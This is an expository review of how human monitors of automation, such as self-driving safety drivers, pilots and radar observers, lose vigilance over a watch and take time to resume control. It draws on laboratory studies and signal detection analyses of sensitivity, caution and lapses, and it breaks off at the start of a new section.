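# Vigilance decrement and takeover performance of people who monitor automation

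## The job of the passive monitor

A passive monitor is a person who watches an automated process and acts only when it fails or signals that they must step in. Examples are airline pilots during much of a flight, operators in power station control rooms, and drivers of cars that steer themselves. This arrangement assumes that the person will catch the machine's errors. Psychologists have studied that assumption by measuring how people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them, or respond more slowly, as a watch goes on, which they call the vigilance decrement. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured how long people need to resume control of a vehicle that has been driving itself, and how well they then control it.

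### A test driver with nothing to do

Few passive monitors have less to do than the test drivers of self-driving cars, often called safety drivers. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo tries to limit the risks of fatigue during testing. According to the paper, the test driver oversees the car while it drives itself, and does not navigate, plan its path or work the controls. The driver must be ready to take over, for instance if they judge that a situation may be beyond what the software can currently handle.

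Suppose such a car has needed no help for three hours, and a low object now lies in its lane. One of the 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies interviewed for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) said their company had told drivers that the radar often misses low objects. If the radar misses this one, only the driver can prevent a collision. The driver has to be looking at the road and notice the object, then understand that the car will not slow down, and then brake or steer while there is still room.

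A driver can notice what is happening without understanding it. The driver who knew about the radar added that the knowledge was hard to use when an obstacle appeared suddenly, and that they had learned more from one fright than from the briefing. Another told Chu and colleagues that engineers give only a rough idea of what a software update has changed and do not know when the car might malfunction. Drivers would have these problems even if they never looked away from the road. Favaro and colleagues similarly say that an assessment of a driver's engagement should cover whether the driver understands the need to act, because looking at the threat or holding the wheel does not establish that.

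People can also act late for reasons unrelated to inattention. Some of the Chinese companies wanted their drivers to wait before taking over, so that engineers could record what the car would do in an awkward situation. Others told drivers to take over as soon as they had any doubt. Of the 26 drivers, 21 said they preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct.

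All three steps draw on the same few seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres a second, so an object that first becomes visible 70 metres ahead leaves about five seconds for noticing, understanding and acting together. Researchers call this interval the time budget. Two seconds spent looking at a telephone come straight out of it. Because each step depends on the one before, the chance that the backup works, or catch probability, is a product:

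catch probability = P(notice) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(act in time, having understood)

A driver who managed each of the three steps nine times in ten would prevent the collision about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figures are invented, but they show how a backup that is fairly reliable at each step can still fail more than a quarter of the time.

### Operators, monitors and people on call

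A person who drives by hand is an active operator, and doing the work keeps them informed. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) describe how the driver looks at the near and the far road, turns the wheel, feels the car respond and looks again. A passive monitor must also know what is happening, but no longer does the steering that made looking necessary. Merat and colleagues review experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the manual control loop detected changes in an aircraft's control behaviour more slowly, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in it.

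A person on call has no duty to watch. A night-shift doctor asleep in the hospital is on call, and so is the user of a car designed to warn them before they need to intervene. Merat and colleagues, an international working group from universities, research institutes and car makers, describe these differences in terms of a "loop". A driver who controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop. A driver who monitors without controlling is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of it, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these states as levels of engagement on a continuum. By their definition, monitoring requires both attention and an understanding of how the situation will develop.

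Being in or out of the loop describes a person's state, whereas "monitor" and "on call" describe what the person has agreed to do. The difference matters when a passive monitor stops watching, because the monitor is then in the same state as a person on call but cannot rely on a warning.

Supervisory control is a broader term than passive monitoring. It covers any work in which a computer handles the moment-to-moment control while a person directs and oversees it. A supervisor who keeps changing settings or goals has plenty to do. The work becomes passive monitoring when the process runs for long periods without needing such changes.

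Many jobs involve some passive monitoring. National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on sustained attention, names air traffic control, nuclear power plants, industrial inspection and the monitoring of patients' vital signs. Radar operators are the classic case, but they watch for something in the outside world, such as a ship or an aircraft, whereas a pilot or control-room operator must also watch for faults in the machine doing the work. This difference matters when applying the older research. Airline pilots have long training, yet Favaro and colleagues cite aviation research that recorded microsleeps, or sleep episodes of a few seconds, among them. Chu and colleagues summarise a study of train drivers on Helsinki's automated metro that found both monotony and the risk of having to make decisions in exceptional situations.

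Safety drivers have done the job on a large scale. By 2020 Waymo's cars had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The job title "remote supervisor" is less informative because it can cover different duties. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes remote assistants who were on call to help the car but could not drive it, and the car did not need them for anything safety-critical or urgent. A remote worker who had to spot and correct a car's mistakes would be a passive monitor and would have to complete the same three steps from a distance.

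### Who watches the road

The car industry sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level by the role the design gives the person and the system, regardless of what either does in practice. For example, a driver who ignores the road while the car controls its own speed still has the role of driver.

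| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The driver, after a takeover request or an evident failure |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car |
| Level 4 prototype with a safety driver | The car and the safety driver | The safety driver, where the car cannot cope |

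At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver supervises. This is a monitoring job because, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning".

At Level 3 the car also monitors the road. The person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user, who must respond to takeover requests, which are the system's warnings to resume control. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving that follows SAE's wording, adds a duty to respond to evident vehicle failures, which presumably include faults that a person can feel or hear without watching the road. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare for the handover, which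 is immediate at Level 2. If the driver does nothing, SAE International allows for the car to fall back on a measure such as stopping in its lane.

A Level 4 system does not depend on a driver to rescue it within the conditions it was designed for, and it must bring itself to a safe state even after a complete loss of power. Level 4 prototypes still have safety drivers because the level describes the design, and a prototype may not yet perform as intended. Favaro and colleagues note that a car designed for Level 4 keeps that label while a person monitors it during testing. The safety driver's job is closer to that of a Level 2 driver, who must watch all the time and step in without being asked. Test drivers of Level 3 prototypes in China likewise had to judge risk continuously and take over before it materialised, although the user of a finished Level 3 car would have no such duty. The work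 now has its own qualification, and SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets up an examination for it.

### Announced and silent failures

The levels matter to a study of human backups mainly because they determine what kind of failure the person has to handle. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives an example of an announced failure. A Level 3 car driving itself in congested motorway traffic meets emergency workers who are directing vehicles off at an exit because of a serious crash. The system issues a takeover request, and the person drives the car by hand. The request completes most of the first step for the driver, who does not have to discover that something is wrong but still has to look up, make sense of the scene and steer.

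The driver gets no request to take over for the low object in the lane, because the software cannot report an object that it has not detected. The same fault creates the danger and prevents the warning. Such a silent failure requires everything that an announced failure does, but it also requires vigilance, because the driver must have been watching before there was any sign of trouble. Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to be prepared for both kinds of failure. A Level 3 design depends on the system recognising its own limits early enough to ask for help. If it fails to do so, the driver may be reading, which Level 3 permits.

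Laboratory work gives reason to expect very different results from failures that come with a takeover request and failures that are silent. The National Academies chapter reports that observers detect strong signals more often than faint ones and keep up their performance better over a long watch when signals are strong, and that they are more likely to miss brief signals. A takeover request can be loud and continue until the driver responds, whereas a silent failure may begin as a slight drift towards the edge of the lane. An experiment in which every failure comes with a request therefore measures drivers' readiness to respond, but cannot show how many of those failures they would have missed without one.

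Merat and colleagues suggest that cameras and sensors that monitor the driver can help keep attention on the road when the driver has to supervise. When the driver only has to answer a request, the equipment need only establish that the person is present, awake and able to perceive the alert. They add that a system may perform less well in practice than it was designed to, in which case even a driver formally on call may need to keep watching. A person with little to do may also struggle to stay awake. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) reports a study in which 40 people talked with a voice assistant during a monotonous automated drive on a test track, in an attempt to counter passive fatigue, the tiredness and disengagement that come from having too little to do.

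### From radar watches to cars

The problem came to light in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they kept watch. They were thoroughly trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, which led to Norman Mackworth's laboratory experiments. As computers took over the control of aircraft and industrial plants, the same difficulty spread to people who monitored machines. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a shift from active to supervisory control, and a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control described leaving the controller "out of the loop". In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the resulting paradoxes in "Ironies of Automation". The problem reached cars later. SAE International first issued its levels of driving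 automation in 2014, and in 2018 a test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Google had already seen this problem in its own cars. In 2012 and 2013 it let employees from outside the project use an early system that drove the car within its lane on motorways and needed constant supervision. The employees received two hours of training and knew that the company was monitoring them. Favaro and colleagues report that some still fell asleep for extended periods, and that every participant had shown clear inattention by the end. Participants behaved incautiously in 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes and in 11 per cent of those shorter than 15 minutes.

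Longer sessions offer more chances to misbehave, which explains some of that gap. At a constant rate, though, a session would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to reach 66 per cent, so a real decline with time is plausible. The report gives neither the number of participants nor a precise definition of incautious behaviour. Waymo, which sells cars that need no driver, cites the episode as one reason for its decision to build them.

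The Chinese safety drivers gave a nearly opposite account. Of the 26, 24 said that they paid much more attention when supervising than when driving by hand, and few mentioned any decline over time. They worked on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a stretch, and their own safety was at stake. They also had jobs to protect, and Chu and colleagues do not rule out that some were reluctant to admit lapses. The drivers also may not have noticed their lapses, because vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, according to Favaro and colleagues.

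Interviews and footage from one company cannot establish how fast alertness falls or under what conditions. Studies also need to measure how long a person takes to resume control, because even an alert driver may need more time than the situation allows. Drivers often have only a few seconds. A pilot at cruising altitude or an operator in a control room may have longer, and findings from driving studies may not apply to them.

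## The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth devised a task to measure how vigilance falls during a watch. Nobody could count the submarines that radar observers missed over the Bay of Biscay, so he needed a task in which he knew when every critical signal occurred. A critical signal is the rare event that a monitor is there to detect. Anyone can do Mackworth's task easily if it lasts only a minute.

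### Mackworth's clock

*Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a task in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move in steps around a plain white surface, like the hand of a clock. The pointer moved one equal step each second, but occasionally it skipped a position and moved twice as far. The participants, British military personnel, had to report each of these double jumps.

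Shalev gives the schedule as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, but a popular account, io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, gives about 12 in half an hour. The two figures would agree if each half-hour had 12 signals in the first 20 minutes and none in the last 10. Participants saw between 24 and 36 signals an hour among 3,600 movements, so at least 99% of the movements were ordinary steps. The event rate, the number of signals and non-signals that a monitor must judge per minute, was 60.

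Some participants watched for one hour, others for two, and a third group for two half-hours with a break between them. Mackworth also gave some of the two-hour watchers a second task. One group had to wait for a telephone message. Another had a second display that showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned this group to expect more signals at that point, but according to Shalev, the warning did not affect their performance.

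According to the National Academies chapter, detections fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Shalev describes a sharp drop after the first half-hour and low performance from then on, but says the group that took a break recovered fully. The accounts differ slightly on when the loss began. Scoring a watch in half-hour blocks could not resolve this difference, because the first block has to serve as the baseline even if performance was already falling during it.

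### How quickly detection falls

Researchers later found the same kind of decline with other displays, but at different levels and speeds. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three curves from different laboratories that Jerison and Pickett compared in 1963. All three came from watches with about 30 signals an hour, in which observers knew where a signal would appear.

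| Curve | Signals detected at the start | Signals detected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 85% | about 75% |
| B | about 67% | slightly above 50%, after 120 minutes |
| C | about 72% | slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes |

The curves differ in level, meaning the share of signals that people detect at a given moment, and in slope, meaning how fast that share changes. The gap between A and B at the start is wider than the loss on either curve during the watch. C starts above B but falls to about the same level 40 minutes sooner. When a person serves as a backup, the signals they miss are what matter. On curve A, misses rise by two-thirds, from 15 to 25 in every hundred signals, even though the curve looks the mildest. Its detection rate falls by 10 percentage points, or about 12 per cent of the starting level.

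Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, looked for a common curve in 37 studies of simple visual signals. Plotting all their results against time showed no clear pattern, and sorting the studies by how often signals or events occurred did not help much. He found a pattern only when he grouped the studies by the percentage of signals people detected at the start. On average, detections fell by about 10 percentage points, with roughly as many studies above that figure as below it. Half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Studies in which people detected only 30 to 39 per cent of signals at the start showed no decline.

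Few of these studies had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so Teichner took the highest score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. He was certain that the resulting estimates contained large errors. His method can exaggerate the loss, because a score that is high partly by luck tends to be followed by a lower one. It can also understate the loss when a study reported only an average for the first 30 minutes.

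Averaging scores over half-hours can hide much of the decline in detections. Jane Mackworth (1965), in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, asked housewives in separate booths to watch a continuously moving clock hand and report when it paused for a fraction of a second, which it did 180 times in the hour. In one group, which watched for pauses of a quarter of a second, detections fell from 72 per cent in the first ten minutes to 63 in the second and 57 in the third, and then stayed between 56 and 59. In a comparison group with a shorter pause and a different dial, they fell from 70 to 59 to 45 per cent and then varied between 42 and 46. Averaged over half-hours, the comparison group's scores would be 58 and 44 per cent, a difference of 14 points, although detections fell by 25 points within the first half-hour.

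For simple signals, the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. The National Academies chapter bases this range on a later paper by Teichner, so it is probably not independent of his 37 studies. The decline can begin much sooner on harder tasks. The chapter cites a 1983 experiment by Nuechterlein and colleagues in which observers had to recognise blurred digits shown in rapid succession, and their performance fell within the first few minutes. When Jerison gave observers three displays to watch at once, he found a decline from the first signal onwards. Shalev regards it as an open question whether a decline over minutes and one that takes most of an hour are the same phenomenon. If they are not, a five-minute laboratory test may be a poor guide to how someone will perform on a long watch.

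### What makes the loss steeper

Event rate may be the most powerful influence. At five events a minute, an observer has 12 seconds between events and can rest for most of that time, but at 30 a minute the gap is two seconds. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect fewer signals at faster rates, respond to them more slowly and tend to show a steeper decrement. The effect remained when experimenters added signals so that they made up the same proportion of events at both rates, so the rarity of signals cannot fully explain it. Performance also suffers when events come at irregular intervals, because the observer cannot tell when it is safe to look away.

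This finding is hard to apply to driving because the events on a road can't be readily counted. Teichner had a similar problem with clock hands that sweep round without stopping. To count the non-signals, an experimenter must divide the movement into units, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. A busy street plausibly resembles a task with a high event rate, and an empty motorway one with a low rate, but neither has a specific rate that one could look up on a laboratory curve.

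Detection also declines more when signals are faint. Lengthening a brief signal helps, up to about four seconds, according to the National Academies chapter. Teichner describes an experiment by Baker in which a hand swept round once a second and occasionally paused. The decline was broadly similar to that in other studies when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but losses were very large at the shortest durations. Teichner also found that losses tended to be greater when the eyes had to follow a moving pointer or adapt to flashing lights, which he attributed to eye fatigue. He thought these displays were probably closer to practical work than steady ones.

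The effect of uncertainty on the slope is less clear. People detect signals faster and more accurately when the intervals between them are regular. When signals can appear in several places, people detect fewer of them and favour the places where signals are most likely. These results, which the National Academies chapter reviews, concern the general level of performance and do not establish that uncertainty also makes performance fall faster.

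Having more to watch does not always steepen the decline either, despite Jerison's result with three displays. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, a report on research led by Jack Adams, describes watches of two and a half to three hours over complex displays of letters and numbers. In experiments by Adams and his associates with 6 to 36 signal sources, the decrement was small or absent, although people still missed signals. The National Academies chapter does not resolve this conflict but suggests that practice may partly explain it. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, performed steadily, while performance still declined on tasks that needed deliberate effort.

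Detection can decline even without long gaps between signals. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded when one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection fell over time even though these longer images made up 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the stream. That is at least 7 a minute, a far higher rate than on Mackworth's clock.

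### Slower responses

Response time is a second measure of the vigilance decrement, because a person may detect signals as reliably as before but take longer to react. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which response times rose during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. In another experiment from that year, Jenkins had people watch a clocklike device for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As the watch went on, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the light. They were also best at detecting double steps when they were responding quickly.

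In 1966 Buck concluded from such results that slower responses and missed signals reflect the same psychological change. Teichner disagreed, and left response times out of his analysis because he thought they involved a different task or process. If an experimenter counts only responses made before a deadline, a response after the deadline is recorded as a miss.

Such deadlines may explain some of the decrement that researchers have attributed to memory. Earlier studies had usually found a steeper decrement when observers had to compare each event with a remembered standard than when they could see everything they needed. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, suspected that memory tasks take longer, so that more responses come too late to count. Students played air traffic controllers for 40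 minutes. Every two seconds a pair of coloured letters appeared, and 40 of the 1,200 pairs signalled a collision. One group compared the two letters with each other, and the other compared them with a combination held in memory. Beforehand, the researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed visible so that everyone would start at about the same level of performance.

Both groups detected fewer collisions as time went on and took longer to respond to the ones they detected. The two groups were about equally accurate when the researchers counted every response, but the memory group did worse when only responses within 1.5 seconds counted. The gap between the groups did not grow significantly during the watch in either analysis. The memory demand thus appears to have lowered overall performance by slowing people down, without making performance decline faster, although the paper's abstract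 describes the result as a difference in the size of the decrement. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in the rate of decline.

Recordings of eye movements showed that, as the watch went on, participants took longer to look at the first letter, to move on to the second and to respond after seeing it. The last stage slowed the most. Participants also became less likely to look at both letters before the pair disappeared.

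For some monitors, response time is the more useful measure. Teichner remarked that an observer would eventually detect a signal that lasted indefinitely. An operator may therefore miss hardly any warning lights that stay on until seen, yet take longer and longer to notice them. Whether this matters depends on how much time the operator has. Another half-second makes little difference to an operator with ten minutes to act, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres in that half-second.

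### Low detection without a decrement

Suppose two people watch Mackworth's clock for two hours, with 12 signals in each half-hour. The first detects half the signals throughout, 24 out of 48. The second detects 85 per cent in the first half-hour and 75 per cent after that, about 37 in total. Only the second person shows a vigilance decrement, but the first is a much worse monitor. Replacing the second person every half-hour with someone fresh and equally good would catch about four more signals. The same rotation among people as poor as the first would catch no more, because the first person's detection rate doesn't fall over time. That person needs a clearer signal, more training or different work.

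Performance that stays level throughout a session can therefore have been poor from the start. Teichner found only two acceptable sets of results from simulated radar, the task that first prompted research on vigilance, and neither showed a decline. In one of them, however, people detected only 30 to 39 per cent of the signals at the start. Level scores can also hide an early decline. If performance drops in the first few minutes, as it did on Jerison's three displays, an experimenter who begins scoring after ten minutes will see only the low level that remains.

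The detection rates in these experiments may also overstate how well people detect failures in reliable automation. Teichner points out that an experimenter needs at least two signals in a period to calculate a percentage, so laboratory signals come many times an hour. A safety driver may wait days for a serious failure. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent, and those who first train with frequent signals do better afterwards. But a car that brakes for no reason is much easier to notice than a double jump. The laboratory results are better evidence that detection tends to fall during a watch than of how many failures a particular monitor will catch.

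Sleepiness is a separate problem, although it often accompanies the decrement. A person who has slept badly may detect few signals from the start and show no decrement. The two effects can also add up. The National Academies chapter describes people as especially poor monitors after disrupted sleep, and a tired person can easily fall asleep during a dull watch. Someone who falls asleep misses every signal until they wake, which would make the group's average detection rate fall more steeply even if the others were performing as well as before.

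Time of day can cause a similar confusion. Most people become less alert late at night whatever they are doing, so a fall in detections between midnight and two in the morning could come from the hour, the length of the watch or both. An experimenter can separate the two effects by starting people at different times and testing them all at two o'clock. If people who have just started miss as many signals as those who have been watching since midnight, the length of the watch is not the cause.

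## Sensitivity, response criterion and lapses

People may detect fewer signals later in a watch for several reasons. They may become worse at telling signals from ordinary events. They may tell them apart just as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting a signal. They may also stop taking in the display for a while. All of these lower the percentage of signals detected, so a researcher who records only that percentage cannot tell what has changed. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, many studies still rely heavily on that percentage, on accuracy or on response times.

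### Hits and false alarms

Researchers can separate some of these causes by counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal when there is none, as well as hits, which are reports of a real signal. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, uses both counts. The hit rate is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*).

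The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. The amount varies even among identical events, because the display and the observer's own perception are both noisy. Signals produce more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages, so an observer with a higher c makes fewer reports of either kind. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, then:

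d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table applies the formulas to an invented observer whose hit rate falls from 85 to 70 per cent during a watch.

| Stage of the watch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
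| Start | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, if false alarms fall | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, if false alarms rise | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |

If false alarms fall to 2 per cent, the observer distinguishes signals almost as well as before and has mainly become more cautious. If they rise to 13 per cent, c is unchanged and only sensitivity has fallen. If they stay at 5 per cent, d′ falls and c rises. c can rise even if the observer keeps the same cutoff, because the midpoint moves when signals become harder to distinguish. So a difference of three false alarms per hundred non-signals determines whether an experimenter finds that sensitivity has held roughly steady or fallen by a fifth.

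### Criterion or sensitivity

In 1963 two teams applied this method to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions about sensitivity, as *The vigilance decrement* recounts. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious during a watch while their sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity (d′) fell.

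Detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence about what causes a decline. Two years later they used a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. People judged every flash and said whether they were sure, and d′ again showed no sign of falling. Mackworth and Taylor's observers made many false alarms in most conditions, which makes d′ easier to estimate. Their d′ also fell in forced-choice tests, where observers must choose between alternatives, so their willingness to report a signal does not affect the result.

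Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity (d′) falls only when a task demands difficult adjustments of the senses. According to the Dalhousie review, this is unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were moderately difficult. Event rate was a more promising explanation, because in 1965 Mackworth had people look for brighter flashes and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. But in a 1970 review, Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ had not fallen. In 1977 Swets concluded that the consistent change was towards a stricter criterion, and that where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

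In 1979 Raja Parasuraman sorted the published tasks by their demands and concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Even then, it may not fall. Researchers call tasks that require this comparison with memory "successive". In a "simultaneous" task, everything the observer needs for the judgement is present at once.

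Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, every sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone within it. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one, so people had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both rates, so people almost certainly became more cautious in each case. Their d′ fell only in the successive task at the faster rate. Similarly, in an experiment with pairs of lights, d′ fell when the signal was a slight dimming of both lights, but not when one light dimmed and the other stayed bright for comparison.

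The Dalhousie review offers a possible explanation for this difference that does not depend on memory. The nervous system may respond less and less to a sound that keeps repeating, and a slightly louder tone resembles the ordinary tones far more than a tone in noise resembles plain noise. Parasuraman's experiments do not rule this out.

A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they subtracted the sensitivity score in the last period of the watch from the score in the first, then divided the difference by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time. That divisor is roughly how much people's scores vary from period to period for reasons other than the average trend. The mean effect was 0.73 and the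 median 0.55, so a typical loss was between half and three-quarters of this background variation. These figures are not in units of d′, and converting them into missed signals would require each study's data. Each study supplied more than three conditions on average, so the 138 conditions were not independent experiments.

The losses only partly followed Parasuraman's rule. They were larger at faster event rates when people had to remember a physical standard such as loudness, but also when they judged letters or digits that were all in view. They were slightly smaller at faster event rates when people had to remember a standard for letters or digits, or judged physical features that were all in view.

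### False alarms close to zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses of sensitivity are illusory. An observer who becomes more cautious should produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If the observer already makes almost no false alarms, only the hits can drop much, and the formula for d′ then gives a lower value.

Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout a watch and judges 300 non-signals in each half. If the hit rate falls from 85 per cent in the first half to 70 per cent in the second, the theory predicts about half a false alarm in the first half and fewer than a tenth of one in the second. More often than not, the observer makes none in either half. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, the experimenter substitutes a small number, such as half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.97 to 3.46, although the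 observer has only become more cautious.

Switching to A′, a popular alternative to d′, does not solve the problem. *The vigilance decrement* summarises simulations in which McCarley and colleagues (2021) kept true sensitivity constant, and A′ still fell as the criterion moved away from neutral. Another measure, corrected for small counts, was less affected by this shift.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking participants to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The other group also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, as often as targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets with those to all other words, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared targets with lures alone, the second group still became more cautious but lost no sensitivity.

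Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, agree that very low false-alarm rates are a limitation of the method, but reply that such rates also distort measures of caution, so a low rate cannot establish that caution was the true cause. They also object that lures create a third kind of event, while the formulas assume only two kinds and a single cutoff. A person might use one cutoff to separate objects from animals and another to separate four-legged animals from the rest. Finally, participants did the 12-minute task online, wherever they liked, and judging the meaning of words may differ from watching for a faint light.

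A laboratory study by the five researchers who wrote the reply somewhat weakened the objection about online testing. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, tested 130 people and replicated the result when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. According to the Dalhousie review, Luna and colleagues (2021) reported related evidence from a different task. In their data, sensitivity appeared to fall only among participants whose false-alarm rate was close to zero, and not among those who began with a relatively high rate.

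The floor on false alarms cannot easily explain Mackworth and Taylor's results, because their observers made many false alarms. More recently, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* found that d′ fell and c rose among people watching a stream of images. But Skinner and Giesbrecht note that false alarms are usually rare in this type of task, so the floor may have contributed to that result.

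### Adding lapses to the model

A lapse, a moment when the monitor is not processing the display at all, can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If the invented observer with 85 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms takes in nothing during a fifth of the events and reports nothing then, hits fall to 68 per cent and false alarms to 4 per cent. The formulas give a d′ of 2.22 and a c of 0.64, as though the observer had become less sensitive and more cautious, but neither sensitivity nor criterion has changed for the events the observer attends to. Lapses might even explain the fall in Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice tests, since people can only guess about a signal they did not take in.

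Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, so they cannot determine four unknowns: the observer's sensitivity, cutoff, lapse rate and tendency to guess "signal" during a lapse. McCarley and Yamani (2021) therefore proposed that experimenters vary the strength of the stimulus and plot how often people report a signal at each strength. The result is usually an S-shaped curve.

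When people are more cautious, they need a stronger stimulus before they report it, which moves the whole psychometric curve sideways. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person can miss even an obvious signal. Guesses raise the bottom.

McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in a watch and found more caution, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual position. They found more caution and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity, although an earlier analysis of the same data with A′ had shown a loss. To explain the difference from McCarley and Yamani's result, they suggested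 that observers in that study had to hold a standard in memory, and that this memory became less exact. Someone monitoring automation whose memory of the normal reading drifts would likewise miss faults, even with good eyesight.

Later experiments give less support to a loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks in visual noise 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity but found decisive evidence against one. They found equally strong evidence for more caution and more lapses, and traced an apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to an unsuitable statistical model. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) report a preregistered replication, whose plans they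 published in advance, and attribute the largest part of the decrement to caution and lapses.

Gyles and colleagues conclude from the earlier studies of such curves that increased caution accounts for most of the fall in detections. Their own experiment was more like reading instruments than watching for faint lights. People saw columns of three-digit readings and judged whether the numbers came from a "signal" source with a different average. By the last four minutes, lapses were more common, but people's estimates of the average had become more accurate. These changes partly cancelled out, and responses changed little overall.

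These models also have the weakness of treating attention as either on or off. A person half listening to the radio may take in the display poorly without missing it altogether. Depending on the model, an analyst might count that as a lapse or as a temporary loss of sensitivity.

### Why rare signals lead to fewer reports

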